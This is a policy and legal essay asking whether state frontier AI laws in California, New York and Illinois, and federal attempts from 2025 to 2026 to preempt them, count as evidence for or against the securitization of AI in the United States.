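# State frontier AI laws and federal preemption as evidence against the securitization of AI

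## Securitization and the division of power over AI in the United States

In the study of politics, securitization means treating an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures outside ordinary politics. Some writers apply the term to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), arguing that control over these models in the United States is passing from legislatures and civilian agencies to the national security state. Yet California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI developers, and since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws. How much either fact counts for or against the claim depends on what securitization requires and what the federal government can lawfully do to a state statute.

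### Securitizing moves and completed securitizations

The concept of securitization comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Its fullest statement is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Security had traditionally meant defending the state against military attack, and by the 1990s other scholars wanted to add poverty, human rights and the environment. Buzan and colleagues kept the narrow meaning of security as survival, but they asked how people come to treat a danger as a threat to survival and set aside whether it really is one.

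In their account, a speaker with some authority, typically a minister or a military leader, declares that something threatens the existence of a thing with a claim to survive. This is often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or the climate. If an audience accepts the declaration, its acceptance legitimizes exceptional measures, such as secrecy, special powers or the use of force. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, quotes the book's description of securitization as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". The size of a danger does not decide whether it is securitized. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments treat road deaths as a routine policy problem and have used terrorism since September 2001 to justify mass surveillance and war.

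The declaration alone is a "securitizing move". It becomes a securitization when the audience accepts it and exceptional measures become possible. The distinction matters for AI because talk of national survival is so common. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how thoroughly the large AI companies adopted security language in their 2025 comments on the federal government's AI Action Plan. The paper argues that such language turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. Companies can use it to ask for less government as easily as for more. Amazon, for example, told the government that open markets and "technological dynamism" would best serve national security. The number of speeches about China or superweapons is therefore weak evidence of who controls AI.

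The theory's weak spot is that acceptance is harder to observe than talk. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, criticizes the 1998 criterion as vague. The threat has to gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but nobody has said how to measure resonance. One scholar proposed a change of policy as the indicator, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences that disagree. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which the review calls the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers the government to act. By analogy, a vote in Congress would be the clearest sign that an American audience had accepted the securitization of AI. Action by the president alone, which companies then go along with, is harder to classify.

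Two further disputes affect how strict a test the theory provides. McDonald (2008) objects in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the Copenhagen School looks only at the moment when a leader speaks, and so misses security policies that build up in small steps. Other scholars, including Thierry Balzacq, reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics and study the everyday tools and practices of security officials. On that wider view, a classified testing program might count as securitization even if nobody had declared an emergency. The 1998 definition is stricter, and its advantage is that an observer can look for exceptional measures and may find none.

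### Ordinary regulation of a dangerous product

Governments regulate many things that can kill people without securitizing them. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) is the clearest treatment of whether AI is being securitized. It codes 25 texts from American government bodies, scientific organizations and the press, and distinguishes three ways of talking about a danger. The language of threat describes an enemy or an imminent harm and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. The language of risk describes conditions that might lead to harm and justifies precautions, such as safety margins. In the language of normal politics, the issue is one good or harm among others, and legislators trade it off against the rest.

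Federal documents differed widely on this measure. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the coded passages and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the report referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to the two institutions' different roles and, more tentatively, to the party in power. Because a security commission is expected to focus on security, the figures are poor evidence of any trend over time. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States with the European Union and China, likewise finds that American institutions take a risk-based approach, tending to recast AI threats as probabilities to manage through assessment,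 mitigation and market-based rules.

The line Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw between policies is more useful for judging statutes. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that such duties fit comfortably within normal politics, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have similar ones. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above some level of capability would probably need securitization first.

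The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because Biden imposed those reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents power over private industry for national defense. The same reporting duty can rest on an ordinary statute or on a defense power, so its content alone does not show whether AI is being securitized. It also matters who made the rule, who enforces it and whether outsiders can see and challenge it. A law on AI and biological weapons is still civilian oversight if a legislature debates it in public, a civilian agency applies it and courts can review the results. *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, an essay in the political science blog The Loop, lists coordination within the executive branch, classified evaluation and less transparency as the usual marks of securitization.

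### The claim about frontier AI

The claim tested here is that decisions about who may build, examine and use the most capable models are moving from open politics to a small circle of security officials. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, makes this claim about access to models. *Locked Down* (2026), by the policy writer Anton Leicht, makes it about AI policy in general, which he sees drifting toward the intelligence agencies. Early signs include a national security memorandum of October 2024 and the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes in 2025.

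These signs are real but ambiguous. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* called the memorandum by far the most comprehensive statement of American security policy on AI to date. Within a month of the memorandum, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, had set up a task force to test models for national security risks. Its members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. By May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, more than ten agencies took part. The security agencies were therefore involved well before President Trump returned to office, and their involvement grew. But the civilian institute chaired the task force from the start, and its successor still does.

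On February 14, 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and with the Home Office on criminal misuse, but would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the laboratory partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward military and security uses of AI. Kyle, as quoted in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had concentrated on security from the beginning. Both men had an interest in playing down the change. Still, dropping bias narrows the institute's work without giving anyone exceptional powers.

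In June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tasked it with testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and with coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards agency. Its agreements with companies are voluntary, and the evaluations it leads are unclassified. Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", a complaint that would be unexpected from a securitizing actor. It fits the administration's early policy, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes as hands-off toward commercial AI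 in the belief that this would win a race with China.

Under the 1998 definition, the signs from 2024 and 2025 amount to a change of emphasis and a good deal of security talk. The case for a completed securitization rests much more on June 2026, when Trump set up a voluntary, partly classified review of frontier models and the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Leicht expects restrictions that begin as overreach, shrink after an outcry, and then stay in place, rather than one dramatic takeover. According to McDonald, the classical theory handles such gradual change badly, so the absence of a declared emergency cannot by itself refute the claim of securitization.

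### How federal law displaces state law

American states have a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, including regulating interstate commerce and providing for defense. Charlie Bullock (2025) writes in *AI Federalism* that, as a rule of thumb, the states' case for regulating is strongest on purely local matters of health and safety, and the federal government's is strongest on interstate commerce and national security. Frontier AI involves all of these. Bullock thinks the federal government would ideally do most of the regulating, because developing frontier models is largely a matter of interstate commerce. Power over AI can therefore move from the states to the federal government for ordinary economic reasons unrelated to securitization.

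Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", though it left alone their rules on airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. Without explicit language from Congress, courts may still find conflict preemption, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. They may also find field preemption, where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act as occupying the field of nuclear plant construction and operation, though many state laws on other matters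 involving those plants survive.

A preemptive statute can set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require employers to pay more. Federal law on medical devices works largely as a ceiling, because it forbids states to impose requirements different from the federal ones. A state frontier AI law stricter than the federal rule would survive a floor but not a ceiling, even if the federal rule demands little. If Congress pairs a ceiling with rules that a civilian federal agency enforces, oversight moves to the federal government but remains civilian. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years without setting any federal rules. Bullock could find no precedent for preemption that broad with nothing in its place. The law professor Alvin Hoi-Chun Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI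 Governance*, argues that the moratorium strained constitutional limits because it would have blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with a federal one.

The dormant Commerce Clause also limits state laws, even when Congress has passed no statute. Courts have inferred this doctrine from Congress's power over interstate commerce, and it bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it excessively. In the early twentieth century, courts used it to strike down state regulation of electricity sold across state lines, and Congress filled the regulatory gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935. An AI developer can similarly argue that one state's rules in practice govern a model sold in all fifty. That argument is weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs,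 although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

A president cannot preempt a state statute by executive order. The law firm A&O Shearman's *White House Issues Executive Order Establishing A National Policy Framework* explains that preemption typically comes from Congress or from valid agency action, and that an executive order mainly directs federal agencies. An agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, Executive Order 14365, therefore repealed none of them. It directed federal officials to look for ways to defeat them, including lawsuits and conditions on federal grants. A state AI law remains binding on the companies it covers unless Congress, a court or an agency with the necessary authority displaces it.

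### Chronology, May 2025 to June 2026

- **May 2025:** The House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **July 1, 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.
- **September 2025:** California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law.
- **November 20, 2025:** Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill.
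- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** New York enacted the RAISE Act, its own frontier AI law.
- **January 2026:** SB 53 took effect.
- **March 2026:** New York amended the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary federal review of frontier models.
- **June 12, 2026:** The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

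## Three readings of what state laws show about securitization

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois may be evidence that control of AI has not shifted to security officials, that it has shifted only partly and the states have a civilian system alongside, or only that Congress has not yet acted. Most of the people who make these arguments were debating whether states should regulate AI, and few had securitization in mind.

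### The laws as counter-evidence

State legislators publicly debated and passed rules for the most dangerous AI models, and put civilian officials in charge. If the United States had come to treat frontier AI as a matter of national survival, decisions about those models should have moved out of the legislatures and been made in secret. SB 53 fits the description of AI policy without securitization in Leicht's March 2025 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, in which governments legislate on the risks as a matter of civilian technology policy and the debate stays public.

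People close to SB 53 come closest to this position. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the think tank Encode who worked on the bill, told The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* that no American jurisdiction had previously said so clearly that catastrophic risk from the most advanced models calls for action. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules, notes that "safety" faded from federal and international language on AI while the state bills kept safety and security central. Calvin was defending a bill and CSIS was comparing regulations, so the counter-evidence reading is pieced together from their arguments. That reading depends on four premises.

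One premise, that the laws cover the models and dangers that worry security officials, is largely true. According to CSIS, all the state frontier bills it examined cover cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most also cover loss of control over AI. But the laws regulate what developers must plan, publish and report. The shift RUSI describes concerns who may use the models, which the state laws leave to the developers. A legislature can therefore keep regulating safety plans while security officials take control of who gets access.

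It must also be true that civilians made the rules in the open and apply them, and the evidence for this is good. California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 over the opposition of OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Eight Californian members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did. Its successor, SB 53, dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to it in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. This is ordinary bargaining over a regulated industry, and security agencies had no visible part in it. According to Lawfare, the finished law requires developers to publish safety reports before they deploy new models and to report serious incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, a civilian agency. In New York, the attorney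 general could sue under the bill as it stood before amendment, according to Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*.

The argument also assumes that the rules matter in practice. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for very advanced AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) observe that the state laws essentially require companies to produce documents they were already producing voluntarily. Lawfare in effect replies that not every company was doing so, citing criticism of xAI for opaque testing. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Only the enforcement record can show whether the assumption holds.

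The argument depends most on its last premise, that securitization would have prevented these laws, and that premise is the weakest. Federal security officials have no power to stop a state legislature, and a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order. Securitization could therefore be well advanced in the federal government while California kept passing bills. It is also unclear whether security officials would object to these laws, since an intelligence agency loses nothing when a developer has to write a safety plan. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed and that modest ones resembling industry practice became law.

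The dates weaken the premise further. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, and Illinois in early 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the White House began to consider government review of models before release. The federal measures that best support the securitization claim followed in June. Because the state laws passed before those measures, they cannot show whether the measures changed who holds power. Whether all three laws survive is better evidence.

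The premise also assumes that securitization brings more government control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a different pattern, in which policymakers dismantle safety rules because they believe dominance in AI will make the country secure. If securitization takes that form in the United States, state safety laws are among its likely targets, and their survival is stronger evidence against it. But companies seeking lower costs would also oppose these laws, so the purpose of federal preemption matters here.

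### Two tracks side by side

On the coexistence reading, that last premise is weak, because the American system lets states run civilian oversight while federal security agencies build their own, and neither has to displace the other. *Soft Nationalization*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the federal government will seek significant control over uses of AI that involve national security, such as cyber operations, weapons and keeping the technology from China, but little ownership of AI companies and less control over commercial and civilian uses. Combined with the state laws, this would produce two tracks, with states overseeing civilian uses and the federal government controlling security uses.

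Winter and Bullock give a practical reason for such a division, although they are writing about what good policy would be. They argue that public disclosure works at state level because academics and civil society groups can study what companies publish. They would leave confidential reporting of sensitive details to the federal government, because states generally lack the capacity to handle such material securely and would get little use from it.

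Events in 2026 fit this reading well. While SB 53 was in force, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The June 2 order then authorized the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Arms Control Association. A developer can thus fall under both a public definition in a California statute and a designation by an intelligence agency.

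But the federal and state tracks are far from equal. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models on June 12, it took Fable 5 off the market altogether, according to Leicht. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and suggested it might preview how federal regulation of AI will work. Although SB 53 had been in force for more than five months, it gave California no say in the decision. If control means deciding whether people can use a model, only the federal track had it that week.

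On this reading, the state laws refute only the claim that security agencies have completely displaced civilian oversight, which few people make. Leicht treats securitization as a spectrum from the largely civilian internet to the Manhattan Project, and counts any transfer of decisions from civilian and commercial circles to the security world as a step toward the latter. In March 2025 he thought the United States had barely moved. Defense contracts for AI were tiny, and when President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. By the summer of 2026, Leicht considered securitization inevitable. His account gives almost no role to the frontier laws that three states passed between those dates.

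The weakness of the coexistence reading is that nearly any mixture of state and federal activity seems to confirm it. It becomes testable if it includes the claim that the two tracks will remain separate. They might conflict if, for example, classified testing found that a model could help disable a power grid, and state law required the developer to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks. If the developer left out the finding and state officials never learned of it, the civilian track would formally continue, but the important information would be held outside it.

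### A gap that Washington has yet to fill

The strongest evidence for the stopgap reading is that supporters of the state laws have often called them second best. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* described federal legislation as the ideal and state regulation as a backstop in case Congress was too slow, and accepted that federal law could later preempt the states. Winter and Bullock would like a single set of federal transparency requirements to replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Wiener told a Washington conference that SB 53 would make a good national standard, and CSIS thinks the state laws could be a blueprint for a federal one. If even their supporters expect Congress to replace them, the laws are weak evidence of where power over frontier AI will end up.

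This reading has some historical support. Winter and Bullock argue that federal preemption of state rules on an emerging technology has always come after the federal government decided how to regulate it. State laws in the meantime are a normal stage, whether or not the technology later becomes a security matter.

But the gap may last a long time. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball prefer federal safety law and support a ban on state action. A commentary from LawAI, where Winter and Bullock both work, replies that rejecting state laws makes sense only for someone who can describe a better law and has reason to expect it from Congress. Washington also includes several actors. In 2026 the White House was asking Congress for light regulation and preemption while its own officials were considering a review of models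 before release. A temporary arrangement that lasts for years can also shape what replaces it, because companies adapt to its rules and other states copy them.

The stopgap reading is neutral about securitization until a federal statute replaces the state laws. A statute that relied on a civilian agency would keep oversight civilian, while one that gave the same decisions to the National Security Agency would support the securitization claim, regardless of how many state laws had come first.

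### Civilian regulation now or security control later

Some advocates of AI safety make the related argument that governments will not leave a technology with large military uses alone once its dangers become obvious. They expect governments to act with whatever staff, information and legal powers they have at that point. The response can be limited and open to challenge if civilian agencies are ready. Otherwise, officials will improvise with emergency and national security powers, and those who gain control will be hard to remove.

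Winter and Bullock make the case most fully. They cite former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government will take over advanced AI in a rushed "Manhattan Project", and argue that such undemocratic outcomes are more likely if public institutions are not prepared. They write that a better-informed government will need a less heavy-handed emergency response. Bullock (2026) treats securitization as one possibility among several and recommends preparations that would be useful in all of them.

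Leicht is more pessimistic and wants to limit the damage. He urges Congress to pass a minimal law soon and to keep civilian agencies and outside evaluators involved. He argues that once information is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the expertise to act, and nobody outside can check that claim. He also warns that laws written in a panic tend to strengthen the executive, as the PATRIOT Act did after the September 11 attacks.

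Others share only part of the argument. In 2024 Anthropic warned that delay could produce "knee-jerk regulation", but it was worried about bad rules and did not mention control by security agencies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls that the company and many safety advocates backed transparency laws to "preserve optionality". He now wants a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block the release of dangerous models. His main reason is the danger of the models themselves, though he also warns that AI could give governments tyrannical power.

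If the argument is right, officials will turn to security powers in a crisis when they lack adequate civilian authority, and will do so less often when they have it. The events of June 2026 fit the first prediction. Congress had passed no frontier AI law, CAISI's agreements were voluntary, and the administration used export controls. An essay in War on the Rocks argues more generally that an evaluator without legal authority leaves the government reaching for "ill-fitting emergency tools". The second prediction remains untested because no comparable crisis has occurred with a federal civilian regulator in place. The June order is also consistent with *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in The Cairo Review. On its account, the government's position is likely to harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable, and a civilian statute might not change that.

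State laws can contribute only modestly to the mechanism. They produce information and a habit of disclosure, but they give no federal civilian agency the power to act, and SB 53 did not prevent the June order. If the argument is right, a federal civilian law should therefore offer far more protection than three state laws. Leicht draws this conclusion when he says that Congress should no longer wait, even if the states can fill in for a while. In this argument, state laws are a cause that might make securitization less likely later, whereas in the counter-evidence reading they are a sign that it is absent now.

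Opponents of regulation predict the reverse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the White House's plan for reviewing models on the ground that government chokepoints expand if nobody checks them. A commentary in the Washington Examiner argued that if the administration abandoned its light-touch approach now, it would probably impose harsher rules when more powerful models arrived. Winter and Bullock answer that reporting duties and whistleblower protections are less open to abuse than emergency powers, and say they left broader emergency powers out of their proposals for that reason. Their answer is convincing for transparency laws but less so for Amodei's regulator, which could stop a product. Illinois offers the opponents some support, since it required the outside evaluation that California had dropped. But that expansion stayed within civilian law, so it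 does not show that civilian rules lead to control by security agencies.

### How far the laws should move a reader's opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement over the laws easier to see. Let S be the hypothesis that securitization is under way and L the fact that states passed frontier AI laws. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a reader starts at 0.5 for S. The reader thinks such laws had a 0.6 chance of passing if securitization is under way, because federal officials could not easily stop them, and a 0.8 chance if it is not. The second figure is below 1 because state bills also fail for ordinary reasons, as SB 1047 did. Then:

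P(S given L) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

The laws lower the probability of securitization slightly, from 0.50 to 0.43. This result depends on the ratio of the chance of seeing these laws with securitization (0.6 here) to the chance of seeing them without it (0.8), and different assumptions about the world change that ratio. The table uses a starting probability of 0.5 throughout.

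| Assumption | Chance of the laws if S is true | Chance of the laws if S is false | Probability of S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials could rarely stop such laws | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Federal officials could and would have stopped them | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Security officials are indifferent to transparency laws | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| The same alarm about AI drives both securitization and state laws | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

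The laws are strong evidence against securitization only in the second row. That row requires either a federal government that is both able and willing to block the states, or a definition of securitization so strict that any surviving civilian law rules it out. In the last row, the laws count slightly in favor of securitization, because frightening capabilities alarm both legislators and security officials.

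Counting the three states separately would exaggerate the evidence, because their laws are not independent. The RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, and The New Republic describes New York as having replicated California's law. Once California had acted, the other states were more likely to follow whether or not securitization was under way. Three independent laws, each with the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, would lower the probability to about 0.30, but the right figure is closer to 0.43.

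A single federal action can outweigh all of this. If the June 12 order was five times as likely with securitization under way as without it, the probability rises from 0.43 to about 0.79. The fivefold figure is also invented, and someone who sees the order as a clumsy use of ordinary trade law would choose a much smaller one.

### Factual questions on which the readings part

- Has any developer changed its safety practices or delayed a model because of a state law? The counter-evidence reading needs such cases, because rules without effect would not show that civilians still have control.
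- Who decided the most disputed model releases of 2026, and under what legal authority? Decisions by security officials favor coexistence over the counter-evidence reading.
- Did the officials who tried to override state laws want security agencies in control, or fewer rules for companies? If they mainly wanted fewer rules, the laws' survival says little about securitization.
- When Congress voted on preemption, did its members accept or reject a claim about national survival? A clear rejection would strengthen the counter-evidence reading.
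- Can companies refuse federal testing in practice, and can outsiders see or challenge the results? Coexistence becomes more plausible if a nominally voluntary system works as a secret licensing system.
- Do state officials learn what federal testers find out about the same models? If they do not, the civilian track may survive without the information that matters most.
- Which agency would enforce the federal bills meant to replace state frontier laws, and would stricter state rules stand? The stopgap reading expects a federal replacement, and the choice of agency would show whether oversight stays civilian.

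## Two accounts of what preemption is for

How strongly the survival of state AI laws counts as evidence about securitization depends on whether federal officials want to remove them to protect national security or to spare AI companies regulation. Supporters of preemption have given both reasons, often together. Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States' Regulatory Efforts* quotes Trump on the December 2025 order, complaining that states were endangering an investment boom and producing "Woke AI", and warning that China would catch up unless there was one federal standard. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, attributes the motives to "conservative ideology, cash, and China".

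### The case for a single federal regime

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, gave a House Judiciary subcommittee the fullest legal version of the security argument in September 2025. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he argued that the Constitution makes the federal government alone responsible for matters affecting the country's economic and political stability. He concluded that because AI threatens national security, the regulation of frontier models falls "squarely and exclusively" to Washington. He drew on the failure of the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which left Congress too weak to deal with wars and other emergencies. He also argued that the states may not step in merely because Congress has failed to act.

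Frazier's main example is biological weapons. AI has made them easier to build, and he cites researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale who concluded that the technical defenses rest on unfounded assumptions. He considers preparing for pathogens that nobody can detect or contain a national task that state laws must not obstruct. This is a good reason to involve the federal government but a weaker reason to exclude the states, because Frazier names no state law that would obstruct such preparations, and the state frontier laws also cover biological weapons.

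Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes the argument from expertise in *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026). He writes that preventing the most serious harms takes technical knowledge and classified systems that only the federal government has. He says states acting alone often have to rely on liability, which punishes a company after the damage. He compares AI with cars, which have to meet federal safety standards before anyone drives them, and he would have CAISI test advanced models. His description of the states does not fit SB 53, which requires safety plans and reports whether or not anyone has been harmed. Lehane also speaks for a company that would rather deal with one regulator than several. But he praises the California and New York laws for moving toward a common standard, and he wants states to keep authority over consumer protection and civil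 rights.

The argument about large states does not depend on secrecy or weapons. Frazier points out that Virginia had about a fifth of the population at the founding but no more authority over national matters than Delaware. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense and over several months, and then offers it everywhere. If California required a change in training, Texans would get the changed model even though they cannot vote out California's legislators. Developers could not afford a separate training run for each state. Frazier says this distinguishes AI from the pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. A farmer could raise some pigs under California's rules and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer cannot divide a model that way.

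*We Shouldn't Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy*, published in the conservative Claremont Institute's The American Mind, gives the version most concerned with security. It describes AI as part of the country's national security infrastructure and objects to any single state having decisive influence over national security. As evidence that commercial models are already weapons, it cites a Chinese-orchestrated cyberattack on about 30 companies, in which the attackers used a version of Anthropic's coding tool with its safeguards bypassed. It argues that China can carry out a single national plan, while American companies face rules from legislators who answer to local voters. The essay concedes that SB 53 is much tamer than it could have been, but objects in principle to a state making such rules.

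Much of this is hard to dismiss as a cover for business interests. The American Mind also attacks the influence of large technology companies and the chip industry's efforts to sell its best products to China. Someone who only wanted lower costs for the industry would have no reason to take those positions.

Most of these writers leave a good deal to the states. Frazier would let them regulate how people use AI, police unfair and deceptive practices, and set conditions for their own purchases. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation would likewise have Congress regulate the development of models and leave their adoption to the states. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a middle position, giving the federal government the main role in defense and cybersecurity and dividing responsibility with the states elsewhere. The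 security argument therefore supports narrow preemption, covering the development of frontier models, but gives no reason for Congress to stop a state from regulating software that screens job applicants.

### The case that preemption is deregulation

Privacy and civil rights groups led the opposition to the 2025 moratorium. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined more than 140 organizations in a letter against it. In a May statement, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, called the ban "a gift to Big Tech" (EPIC, 2025). The letter said that Congress had passed no comprehensive protections, so a ban on state laws would leave people exposed to discrimination and unpredictable safety risks.

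The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, rejected every version of the moratorium. By June the Senate was considering a draft that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. CDT (2025) argued that AI companies in states that took more of the money would have "no accountability for their practices under either state or federal law". In a letter that the California Attorney General published, a group of state privacy authorities likewise warned of a regulatory vacuum that would benefit developers. They called it highly unusual for Congress to displace state law without a corresponding federal law.

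Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, makes the same criticism without objecting to deregulation as such. He considers the 1978 airline law legitimate because Congress had studied a narrow area and decided that nobody should regulate it. The moratorium's supporters mostly did not claim to have reached such a decision about AI. They said Congress would write federal rules later. Bullock replies that a moratorium would make those rules less likely, because Congress would lose much of its incentive to pass federal regulation in exchange for preemption. He adds that the moratorium would stop Congress from learning which state rules work.

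He proposes matching the scope of preemption to the scope of the federal policy. If Congress passed transparency and whistleblower rules for frontier developers, it could displace the parts of SB 53 on those subjects, but it would have no reason to displace state laws on self-driving cars. He considers a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball roughly the right kind of bargain. It would create a federal transparency regime slightly stronger than the state ones and preempt four defined categories of state law for three years.

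The December 2025 order drew the same complaint. EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) observed that the order alludes to security risks but offers no solutions to them. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, called it backward to pause state laws before outlining a replacement. Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers preemption a worthwhile goal. But in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, he described the concerns behind the order as "a matter of false urgency" and found little evidence that state laws were slowing AI development.

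*Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* (Williams and Winters, 2025) offers some evidence for the charge that the industry borrows the language of security. Williams and Winters write that most of the witnesses at a May 2025 House hearing on AI regulation were aligned with the technology industry, and that many representatives wanted to know whether the United States would beat China. In 2023 the heads of Google, OpenAI and Meta had spoken of welcoming regulation, but by 2025 all three were citing the race with China to urge Congress not to regulate in any meaningful way. Williams and Winters work for groups that campaign for regulation, and the executives may have sincerely changed their minds about China, but the change was convenient for their companies.

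Some supporters of preemption openly want less government at both the state and federal levels. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the December order in *Trump's AI order*, subtitled "Preempting the states without unleashing Washington". Transferring control to federal security agencies would be the opposite of that recommendation.

Critics also point to the administration's trade policy. *Friendly Fire*, a post in the personal newsletter nomadsvagabonds, asks how transparency rules can endanger the country's lead over China when the administration was considering sales of Nvidia's near-state-of-the-art H200 chips to Chinese buyers. The inconsistency suggests that rivalry with China was not the only reason for preemption, but it does not show that the rivalry was a pretext, because governments often pursue conflicting trade and security policies.

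### Security arguments against preemption

Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator and secretary of defense, published *Banning AI Regulation Would Be a Disaster* in The Atlantic on the day Trump signed the order. Hagel (2025), whose essay also circulated as "Trump's AI-Regulation Ban Is a Threat to National Security", argues that the danger lies in deploying ever more powerful systems without minimum requirements for safety and transparency. In a passage that NextDraft's *Regulation Relegation* quotes, he writes that the most serious security vulnerabilities involving AI come from the absence of oversight. He argues that clear rules would harden systems against attack, reduce misuse and make models more reliable before the armed forces build them into their own systems.

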